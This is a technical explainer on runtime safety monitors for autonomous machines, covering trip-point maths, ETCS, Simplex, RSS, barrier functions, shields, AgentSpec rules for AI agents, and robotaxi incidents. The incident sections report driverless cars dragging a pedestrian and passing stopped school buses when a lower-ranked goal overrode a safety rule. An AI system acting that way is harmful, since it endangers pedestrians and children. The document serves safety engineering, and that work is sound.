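They also built a checker for lane markings. It tested whether the proposed lane lines were parallel and the right distance apart, and then whether they matched the markings in a signed camera image. In recorded drives, it caught several mistakes by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It also rejected certificates when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded, so it did not fully meet the researchers' definition of "honest".

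One monitor uses lidar to check that detected lane lines lie on the ground, in order to catch cases where sunlight on a concrete barrier looks like a lane line. However, the monitor has to rely on the driving software's calculation of where the ground is.

Certified control therefore only partly answers the objection. It works best for showing that no solid object is in the way, though this still depends on the lidar working properly. The lidar check cannot tell a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss a thin horizontal object such as a parking barrier. The lidar evidence also covers only where things are now, so it cannot prove that a person standing beside the lane will not step into it.

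Checking the evidence also takes time. The lane check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop. If the yard vehicle's checker added that delay before braking, the vehicle would travel another 0.9 m at 5 m/s. Its stopping distance would rise from 4.6 m to 5.5 m, which is more than the 4.7 m at which its sensors reliably detect a person.

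## Calculating when the monitor must step in

Any delay between taking a measurement and applying the brakes increases the distance a vehicle travels before it stops. If the vehicle is accelerating, its speed also increases during the delay. The monitor must therefore step in before the yard vehicle reaches 5 m/s.

### The trip point

Suppose the driving program is accelerating at the vehicle's maximum of 2 m/s² and the monitor trips when the speed reading reaches 5 m/s. The sensor may read 0.1 m/s too low, so the true speed may be 5.1 m/s. In the 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, the vehicle gains another 0.6 m/s and reaches 5.7 m/s. It needs 5.7 m to stop, measured from where the monitor tripped, instead of 4.6 m. If someone is standing 4.7 m ahead of that point, the vehicle hits them at about 2.8 m/s.

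To keep the true speed within the limit, the designers have to subtract the sensor error and the speed the vehicle could gain before the brakes act:

*trip point = limit − sensor error − maximum acceleration × delay*

The yard vehicle's trip point is 5 − 0.1 − (2 × 0.3) = 4.3 m/s. The written rule has a higher threshold, 4.9 m/s, because it is used to judge whether a violation may have happened, while the trip point has to prevent one.

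The delay in the formula runs from when the vehicle passes the trip point to when the brakes take hold, including the wait for the next speed reading, which can be 50 ms. If the designers left that wait out of their 0.3 seconds, the vehicle could gain another 0.1 m/s and the trip point would have to be 4.2 m/s. Giving the trip the same 100 ms grace period as the written rule would lower the trip point by a further 0.2 m/s.

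Each number also has to be a worst case. If the brakes usually act within 0.3 seconds but sometimes take 0.5, the calculation must use 0.5, which gives a trip point of 3.9 m/s. The 2 m/s² figure is for level ground. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s², which lowers the trip point to 4.15 m/s even with a 0.3-second delay.

### What an early trip costs

With a trip point of 4.3 m/s, the driving program's target speed has to drop from 4.7 m/s to about 4.1 m/s. The margin below the trip point is needed because the sensor may read 0.1 m/s too high and the speed will vary a little. At the lower speed, a 100 m journey takes 24 seconds instead of 21.

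Many trips will also be false. A vehicle holding a steady 4.35 m/s was not going to break the limit, but the monitor stops it anyway because it could have started accelerating. Designers can reduce both costs by improving the vehicle:

| Change | Trip point |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 m/s |
| Halve the sensor error to 0.05 m/s | 4.35 m/s |
| Halve the delay to 0.15 s | 4.6 m/s |
| Limit acceleration to 0.5 m/s² at speeds above 4 m/s | 4.75 m/s |

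A better sensor hardly helps here, while gentler acceleration near the limit helps a lot. But something outside the driving program, such as the motor controller, has to enforce the lower acceleration. Otherwise the trip point depends on the program the monitor is meant to check.

People will accept more false alarms from some machines than from others. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) contrasts lift doors with a fighter aircraft. Lift doors that reopen for nobody waste a few seconds, so their designers can accept many false alarms in order to miss very few people. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, and a needless pull-up interrupts the pilot's mission. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

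Its engineers therefore measured how late it could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The engineers decided from the results that a pull-up would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. The aircraft had dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

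The yard vehicle is more like the lift doors, because an unnecessary stop does little harm. But staff who have to restart the vehicle ten times a day may look for a way to disable the monitor.

### How trains warn before they brake

A monitor can also respond in stages. The European Train Control System (ETCS) warns the driver before it brakes. According to the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), an onboard computer predicts how the train's speed would fall under emergency braking. Several times a second, it calculates the last point at which it could apply the emergency brake and still keep the train within the limit ahead.

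This is the yard vehicle's calculation with distance added. The computer assumes that the train is going faster than measured by the speed sensor's maximum error. It also assumes that the train keeps its measured acceleration until the brakes build up force, and that the front of the train is as far forward as the position error allows. SUBSET-041, which sets performance requirements for ETCS, allows a position error of 5 m plus 5 per cent of the distance travelled. A train 1 km past its last reference point could be 55 m further along than its computer calculates, so it has to brake 55 m earlier.

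The yard vehicle faces the same problem when it approaches the loading area at 8 m/s. With no delay or error, it needs 4.9 m to slow to 5 m/s. In the worst case, it is actually travelling at 8.1 m/s and accelerates to 8.7 m/s before the brakes act, covering 2.5 m. It then needs another 6.3 m to slow to 5 m/s. The monitor must therefore trip 8.9 m before the boundary.

On a stretch of track with a constant speed limit, ETCS allows the train to exceed the permitted speed by a few km/h before each response. The European Railway Agency's *DV* (2023), a glossary entry, defines a minimum and a maximum for the emergency-brake allowance, and the system's requirements specification sets the values:

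| Response | Allowance up to 110 km/h | Allowance at 210 km/h and above |
|---|---|---|
| Audible warning | 4 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Normal (service) brake | 5.5 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Emergency brake | 7.5 km/h | 15 km/h |

The driver also gets an early indication to brake before a lower speed limit. Automatic use of the service brake is optional and is meant to avoid frequent emergency braking, which can damage the train and the track.

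These allowances are added above the permitted speed, so they suit a railway whose permitted speeds leave room for a small excess. They would not suit the yard, where an extra 7.5 km/h would let the vehicle reach 7.1 m/s. The yard monitor's stages all have to be set at or below 4.3 m/s. For example, the monitor could alert the driving program at 4.1 m/s, cut power to the motor at 4.2 m/s and apply the emergency brakes at 4.3 m/s. The milder stages should make emergency stops rarer, but they lower the normal driving speed to about 3.9 m/s. The emergency braking threshold cannot be raised to make room for them, because that stage has to work even if the power cut fails.

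The calculation also depends on how reliably the brakes perform. ETCS reduces a train's nominal braking rate by a factor chosen so that an emergency stop on dry rails has a stated probability of reaching at least the reduced rate. A second factor, based on field tests, covers wet rails. The agency warns against confusing the probability used for braking with the computer's safety target, which allows it to fail to command the brakes at most once in a billion hours. A computer that meets this target can still start braking too late if the brakes are weaker than the rate used in its calculation.

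Older systems that react only when a train passes a red signal are, in the agency's words, at most "a parachute that opens up too close from the ground". ETCS, however, can supervise only the limits it has received. The Welsh line that lost its speed restrictions in 2017 was using ETCS.

### States from which the backup still works

A fixed trip point works for a single speed limit, but most dangers depend on several quantities together. Suppose the yard vehicle is doing 4.5 m/s and a person is 3 m ahead. The vehicle has not broken the speed limit or the rule against contact. But it needs 3.9 m to stop, so it will hit the person unless they move, even if it brakes immediately.

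Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that the rules allow from the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. When the yard vehicle is 3 m from a person, its state is recoverable only if it is moving at 3.8 m/s or less. The monitor has to keep the vehicle in recoverable states. Which states are recoverable depends on the backup, because a vehicle that can swerve as well as brake can recover from some states in which braking alone would fail.

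Designers can work out the recoverable states in advance and give the monitor a formula for identifying them, such as the one for stopping distance. This makes the check fast, but for a complicated machine the formula may be impossible to find or may exclude many recoverable states.

The monitor can instead simulate the backup while the machine is running. Auto GCAS predicts the path of its standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up at 5g. It takes over when that path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain. The simulation must end in a state the machine can hold safely. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its backup might end with the aircraft circling in clear air.

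Simulation copes better with a changing environment because the monitor only has to update its inputs. However, predictions become less accurate further into the future. Simulation also checks only a series of moments, so designers need a buffer large enough to cover what might happen in between.

### The Simplex switching test

The Simplex architecture puts this idea into practice. It has a complex main controller, a simpler backup controller, and decision logic that chooses between them. Run-time assurance is the broader name for systems that check or change a controller's commands to keep a machine safe. At each check, a typical Simplex system takes these steps:

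1. It reads the machine's state and the command that the main controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state at the next check if that command goes ahead.
3. It tests whether the backup could still keep the rules from the predicted state.
4. It passes the command on if the answer is yes, and otherwise runs the backup.

If the machine starts in a recoverable state, every command that passes the test takes it to another recoverable state. When a command fails the test, the machine is still in a state that the backup can handle. Safety therefore does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace it without repeating the proof.

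Suppose the yard vehicle's true speed is 4.35 m/s, the monitor checks it every 50 ms, and the vehicle might accelerate fully until the brakes act. If the driving program proposes full acceleration, the vehicle would be moving at 4.45 m/s at the next check and could reach 5.05 m/s before the brakes acted, so the monitor rejects the command. If the program proposes holding the current speed, the vehicle could reach at most 4.95 m/s, so the monitor accepts the command. A monitor with a fixed trip point might have stopped the vehicle in both cases.

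*SOTER*, a 2019 programming system for robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, assumes that the main controller might do anything, and its monitor does not examine individual commands. The monitor switches to the backup if any possible sequence of commands could break the rule within two check periods, because one period may pass before the next check and another before the backup runs. This method needs no knowledge of the main controller, but it switches earlier than a test of the actual command would.

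### Handing control back

The system also needs a rule for when the monitor should stop intervening. If the yard monitor brakes at 4.3 m/s and releases the brakes at 4.29, the driving program can accelerate again immediately. The vehicle will jerk between braking and accelerating, which wears out the brakes and may shake its load loose.

Desai and colleagues prevent this with a stricter condition for handing back control than for taking it. The backup keeps control until no command could break the rule within the next two check periods. In their surveillance drone, the backup lands the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and hands back control only when the charge is above 85 per cent. The yard monitor could hold the brakes on until the vehicle slows to 3.3 m/s. The vehicle would then take half a second to reach the trip point again, even at full acceleration.

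A gap between the two thresholds does not help if the driving program has a lasting fault, because the program will speed up and trip the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if it stays with the backup until a separate release condition is met. That condition might be a fixed time, a particular state or a reset by a person. A sensible rule for the yard vehicle would be to hand control back automatically after one trip but require a person to reset the vehicle after a third trip within an hour.

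The developers of Auto GCAS also specified when it must not act. Their priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. The system does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. The order makes sense when a pilot is on board to fly the aircraft while Auto GCAS is inactive. A driverless vehicle has nobody to take over, so a failed monitor is a reason to intervene.

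ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, sets out a run-time assurance design based on Simplex. It allows several recovery functions, such as separate ones for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. If two recoveries are needed at once, the decision logic also has to rank them. Hobbs and colleagues see the standard as a near-term route to certifying aircraft whose main controller is too complex to verify, and say that its second version also allows designs other than switching.

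### A safe following distance

When another vehicle is involved, the recoverable states depend on what it might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns this into a minimum following distance. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates as hard as it can during its response time, then brakes at a rate it can guarantee:

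*d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/2b − v₂²/2B*

Here *v₁* is the speed of the car behind and *v₂* is the speed of the car ahead. The other variables are the response time *t*, the maximum acceleration *a* during that time, the minimum braking *b* of the car behind and the maximum braking *B* of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the car ahead brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s². The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m during its response, reaches 21 m/s, and then needs 55.1 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 m. The minimum distance between the cars is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m, which is also the gap that the "two-second rule" many drivers learn gives at this speed.

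The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 35 m |
| Response takes 1 s | 57 m |
| Car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32 m |
| Car behind can guarantee 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| Wet road halves both braking figures | 71 m |
| Car ahead hits a wall and stops at once | 65 m |

The braking rate assumed for the car behind matters most on a dry road. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the required distance, so a developer who wants a car to follow closely has a strong reason to choose an optimistic figure. The model doesn't cover the car ahead hitting a wall, because no car can brake that hard. A car following 40 m behind would satisfy RSS and still hit the wreck.

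RSS aims to keep the car from being responsible for a collision, but it does not guarantee that the car will never be in one. For example, it cannot stop another driver from hitting the car from behind. The formula also treats distances and speeds as exact, so the monitor has to add a margin for sensor error, as it does in the yard.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists what a safety model must assume about other road users in common situations, including how hard a car ahead might brake, but does not set the numbers. Two compliant cars could therefore keep different distances from the car ahead, such as 32 m and 40 m. Anyone assessing a car that follows RSS or IEEE 2846 should ask for the values it uses and the measurements that support them.

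### Slowing down gradually with a barrier function

A Simplex monitor leaves the vehicle alone until the last moment and then brakes hard. A control barrier function restricts it gradually instead. Designers choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the system is within the limit and zero at the limit. For the yard vehicle, *h* = 5 − *v*. They then require that *h* never shrink faster than in proportion to its own size:

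*rate of change of h ≥ −αh*

As the vehicle accelerates at *a*, *h* falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes:

*a ≤ α(5 − v)*

The closer the vehicle is to its limit, the less it may accelerate. The constant *α* sets how early the restriction begins:

| Speed | Highest acceleration with α = 1 per second | Highest acceleration with α = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² (the vehicle's maximum) |
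| 4 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² (the vehicle's maximum) |
| 4.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 4.9 m/s | 0.1 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 5.2 m/s | −0.2 m/s² (must brake) | −0.8 m/s² (must brake) |

If the driving program commands more than this, the filter reduces the command to this value. Otherwise it leaves the command unchanged. With *α* = 1, a vehicle that starts at 3 m/s and whose program always commands full acceleration reaches 4.26 m/s after one second and 4.9 m/s after three, and never exceeds 5 m/s. When there are several limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the program's.

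This guarantee assumes that commands take effect immediately. With a 0.3-second delay and *α* = 4, the filter permits full acceleration until the vehicle reaches 4.5 m/s, and the commands already sent then carry it past its limit to 5.1 m/s. With *α* = 1, the same vehicle stays below its limit because the filter starts reducing acceleration much earlier. Subtracting the sensor error from the limit, so that *h* = 4.9 − *v*, compensates for a sensor that reads low.

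A filter like this would let the yard vehicle drive at almost 4.9 m/s instead of 4.1, as long as the motor responds to commands. If the motor could stick at full power, reducing the command would have no effect. The vehicle would still need emergency brakes that trip at 4.3 m/s, and most of the speed gain would be lost.

*h* is harder to choose for distances. It has to include the braking distance as well as the distance to the obstacle, because acceleration affects speed first and distance only later. For a vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s², for example, *h* = *d* − *v*²/8. Leaving delays aside, with *α* = 1 this filter would start to slow a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s when a parked forklift is 8.1 m away, and would brake harder as it got closer. A Simplex monitor would start braking at about 4.6 m, with full force. For machines with many moving parts, Hobbs and colleagues regard finding a large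 enough set of recoverable states as the main difficulty of the method.

### Shields for learned controllers

A shield checks each action that a learned controller chooses and replaces the unsafe ones. The idea came from work on digital hardware. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers build a shield from a few safety-critical rules instead of the whole specification, which keeps the calculation manageable.

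Before the system runs, a program works through a simplified model with a limited number of states and marks every action that could lead to a violation, even several steps later. Suppose a learned controller for the yard vehicle chooses every half second whether to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. At 4 m/s with a person 3.5 m ahead, holding speed would break no rule during the next half second, but it would leave the vehicle 1.5 m from the person when it needs 2 m to stop. The shield therefore replaces "hold" with "brake".

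Researchers also use shields during training so that a robot can learn by trial and error without damaging itself. But the controller may never experience the results of its bad choices and may keep making them. If it does, removing the shield after training would be dangerous.

The methods differ in what designers must supply and what they get in return:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees if the assumptions hold | Main cost |
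|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trip point | Worst-case delay, acceleration and sensor error | One quantity stays within its limit | Lower speed and many false trips |
| Simplex | A trusted backup and a model of how the machine responds to it | The machine stays in recoverable states | Abrupt interventions |
| RSS | Limits on how other drivers accelerate and brake | The car can stop behind a braking car | Long following distances if the limits are cautious |
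| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, a suitable *h* and a motor that obeys | The machine stays within its limits with small changes to commands | Hard to design for complex machines |
| Shield | A model with a limited number of states | No action leads to a violation in the model | The number of states grows quickly |

All these guarantees apply to a model of the machine. If the real brakes are weaker or the messages slower than in the model, the guarantees may not hold for the vehicle, even though the proof is correct.

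### What happened in experiments

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that had to fly between four points. With only the fast, unverified controller, the drone took 10 seconds on average but sometimes hit obstacles. With only the safe controller, it took 24 seconds. When SOTER switched between the two controllers, it took 14 seconds.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 km. The backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the fast controller was in charge for more than 96 per cent of the time. But the drone still had 34 accidents. In every one, the decision logic had switched to the backup, but the operating system did not run it in time. The proof had assumed that the backup would run on time. They believe that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when a program runs, would prevent these accidents, but they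 did not test this. The simulated city also had no wind or moving obstacles.

REDriver, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, changes a driverless car's planned path instead of switching to a backup. It calculates the margin by which the plan obeys traffic law, and if the margin is below a threshold, it adjusts the part of the plan that would raise the margin most. They tested it in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, at three junctions chosen because Apollo tended to break the law there. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that obeyed the traffic-light rules:

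| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Best threshold | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 39 |

These results are direct evidence that the timing of an intervention matters. With a threshold of zero, REDriver often acted too late. With thresholds of 1.0 and above, it changed up to half of all planned paths, including many that were fine, and the results got worse. The best threshold was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the junction. Sun and colleagues found these values on the same junctions for which they report results, so the results would probably be weaker at a new junction.

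At the first two junctions, Apollo mostly broke the rules by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver made it drive on, so the improvement is not purely a gain in safety. REDriver helped less at the T-junction because Apollo's emergency stop command often overrode the adjusted path. Checking and repairing a path took only about 2 ms on average and never more than 12 ms.

Many earlier enforcers could correct commands only at fixed moments, such as once a second. The enforcer that Sarwar and colleagues described in June 2026 can also insert a command between those moments. It represents the safety rule as a hybrid automaton, which combines modes, such as "accelerate" and "cruise", with equations for how speed and distance change in each mode.

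The test case is a car with a faulty cruise control. It starts 95 m behind a car travelling at a steady 13.9 m/s and must stay more than 10 m away. Without the enforcer, the faulty controller accelerates until the gap falls below 10 m. The enforcer delayed the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, inserted a command to cruise at 5.22 seconds, blocked another acceleration at 9 seconds and inserted a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds. When the 15-second test ended, the gap was 55.6 m.

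Each correction took 4.67 ms on average, which is fast enough for a car. But the test simulated only one scenario, ran on a laptop-class processor with no real vehicle, and didn't compare the method with a simpler one. When the test ended, the car was still going slightly faster than the one ahead.

The comparison with a simpler method would have been useful, because the enforcer started slowing the car at a gap of 70 m. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, braking at 3 m/s² from a gap of about 15 m would have been enough. If the car ahead could brake at 8 m/s², the RSS formula with no response time gives about 60 m, including the 10 m that must remain. Whether 70 m is far too cautious or about right therefore depends on what is assumed about the other driver.

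Sarwar and colleagues also specify that a rule can be enforced only if, from every state that obeys it, at least one available command leads to another state that obeys it. A rule that fails this test needs changing before anyone builds a monitor for it. Their method works only for types of hybrid automaton for which a computer can calculate the reachable states.

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, applies enforcement to AI agents that use software tools. It describes a language for writing rules with three parts: an event that triggers the check, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action or asking a person. The rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. In driving tests, vehicles obeyed the traffic laws every time. The checks added only milliseconds. When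 OpenAI's o1 model wrote the driving rules, they prevented violations in only five of eight scenarios, so the results depend heavily on who writes the rules.

Timing is easier for a software agent than for a vehicle. If an agent is about to delete a file, the monitor can block the command and the file stays where it is. A vehicle keeps moving after the monitor blocks its command, so its rule needs a trip point that allows for the distance it will still travel and any speed it may still gain.

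## Choosing a safe response and ranking conflicting rules

When a monitor trips, the vehicle can brake hard, limit the driving program's command, slow down, pull over, hand control to a person or continue on a backup. Hard braking is not always the best response. For each option, designers should check whether the vehicle can do it from its current position and speed, whether it is safe in that place, and whether it depends on the part that failed.

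Suppose the yard vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s when its wheel sensor sticks at 3 m/s. The monitor detects the fault because the radar gives a different speed.

| Response | Can the vehicle do it? | Is it safe here? | Does it need the wheel sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block further acceleration | Yes, at once | Only on level ground | No |
| Slow to 3 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the reading is already 3 |
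| Stop where it is | Yes, within 4.6 m | Yes in the loading area, no in the forklift lane | No |
| Pull over to the wall | Only if the space is free | Yes, unless someone is standing there | Yes, to time the turn |
| Hand over to a worker with a remote control | Only if someone is watching | Yes | No |
| Continue on the radar | Yes, at once | Yes, until the radar fails too | No |

In the loading area, the vehicle should stop. In the forklift lane, it could continue slowly using the radar until it is clear of the lane and then stop. The safe response can change while the vehicle is moving, for example if someone steps into the space it is heading for, so the monitor has to keep checking. The last option on the list should depend on the fewest working parts, which is why brakes that engage when they lose power are so useful.

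*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built to make this kind of choice for a parcel-delivery vehicle. The vehicle has five modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy at lower speed, a remote driver, a driver in the vehicle, and an emergency stop. It makes an emergency stop if an obstacle enters a zone based on its braking path, or if its camera images become too blurred. Only a human safety driver can release the brakes afterwards.

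The remote driver sees the road through the vehicle's own camera and lidar. If a blurred camera caused the stop, the remote driver still relies partly on that camera, whereas a driver in the vehicle can look through the windscreen.

### A robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran the pedestrian over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision-detection program then determined whether the taxi should pull out of traffic or stay put, based on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

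Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h and records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip, caused by the pedestrian's legs, makes it begin a gradual stop |
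| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging the pedestrian about 6 m |

Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 m. The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Pulling over was the planned way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it made the injuries much worse.

The taxi could physically pull over, so the plan passed the first test. It failed the second because a person was under the car. It failed the third because the choice depended on software that had lost track of the pedestrian and misjudged the impact. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

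A simpler rule would have avoided relying on the type of impact:

`G(collision -> F[0,3]((v < 0.1) W cleared))`

After any collision, the car must stop within three seconds and stay still until somebody clears it to move. The taxi detected a collision but recorded the wrong kind, and the rule would still have applied. The brakes would have to lock as soon as the car stopped, because a monitor that acted only after the full three seconds would have allowed more than a second of dragging.

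Koopman similarly recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until all vulnerable road users have been located. Waiting blocks a lane, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's software update would have kept the taxi stationary.

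### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions until staff answered.

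Waiting for a person may be safe for one car, but here hundreds of cars depended on the same staff. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an operator.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all were at dark signals. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 pm.

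*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

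Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. The city thinks its count is too low because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. It did not design its records to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, but the response designed into each car made the fleet depend on how many operators were free. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order.

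Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. A fleet could also have its own invariant, such as "no car waits in a traffic lane for more than two minutes". If the queue is growing, the operator would stop sending cars into the area before any car reaches the limit. Suspending rides does not move cars that are already stuck, and most of the city's incident reports came in after Waymo had suspended rides.

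### Slowing down for floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a defect in which the cars "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

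Slowing is a sensible response to a puddle. In deep water, a car can lose control at a lower speed too, so slowing does not make it safe. A monitor that checks only whether the car responded would have passed this one. It has to check that the car stays out of the water:

`G(deep_water_ahead -> (!in_water W route_clear))`

The car must also recognise the water early enough to stop. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a car that brakes like the yard vehicle needs about 45 m to stop. If it first identifies the water from 30 m away, it enters the water at about 11 m/s. Waymo did not report how far away its car was when it detected the flood or why it continued.

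Waymo first restricted where and when its cars drove. On the day of the incident, it changed their maps and weather controls to keep them off faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. This avoids relying on the car's reaction to water, but it requires the forecast and map to be right. NHTSA recorded in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development.

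### The school-bus recall

In the floodwater case, the car responded too weakly. In 2025, Waymo's cars had the right response to school buses, but a less important goal overrode it.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars did this, but they also had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses and public buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the lights were flashing or the arm was out.

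Those features were not new, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions led some cars to determine that they were in the way. Engineers who tested only whether the release predicted movements more accurately could have missed its effect on the cars' behaviour at school buses.

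| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is back in |
| 25 September | First of 12 related citations |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
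| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour and noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but a child can run out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

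The fix changed the ranking so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The decision to release the fix came 38 days after the first known event, and the fix reached every car 18 days later. A later recall over construction zones also involved a ranking fault.

### What a regression test would have checked

A regression test runs new software through situations that the old software handled correctly. The temporal rule for a car that has stopped for a school bus gives such a test a clear pass condition:

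`G(stopped_for_bus -> ((v < 0.1) W signals_off))`

This would catch a car that stops and then leaves too early. It would miss the first known event, because that car only slowed to 5 mph, so a second rule has to cover the approach:

`G((bus_ahead & signals_on) -> (!level_with_bus W signals_off))`

A car that is behind the bus while its signals are on must not draw level with it until they are off. Together, the two rules could decide the verdict in tests like these:

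| Test situation | Required result |
|---|---|
| The car waits behind the bus on an empty road | It stays still |
| The software predicts that the bus is about to leave, but the signals are still on | It stays still |
| A public bus comes up behind the waiting car | It stays still |
| The car is rolling at 5 mph when the software decides it is in the way | It stops before reaching the bus |
| The signals go off | It drives on within 10 seconds |

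The last test needs its own rule, because a car that never moved again would satisfy both of the others.

The second and third tests matter most here, but only if the software classifies the car as blocking something. In a simulation, testers can set that classification to "true" directly. Doing so would probably have exposed the fault before August, since the features that overrode the stop were already in the software. The simulation must also run long enough, because a 30-second test would miss the fault if the car leaves after 40 seconds.

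### Ranked rules

Designers can prevent this kind of fault by ranking the rules explicitly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy did this. In a rulebook, each possible course of action gets a violation score for each rule, where zero means full compliance. The car compares its options on the most important rule first and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties.

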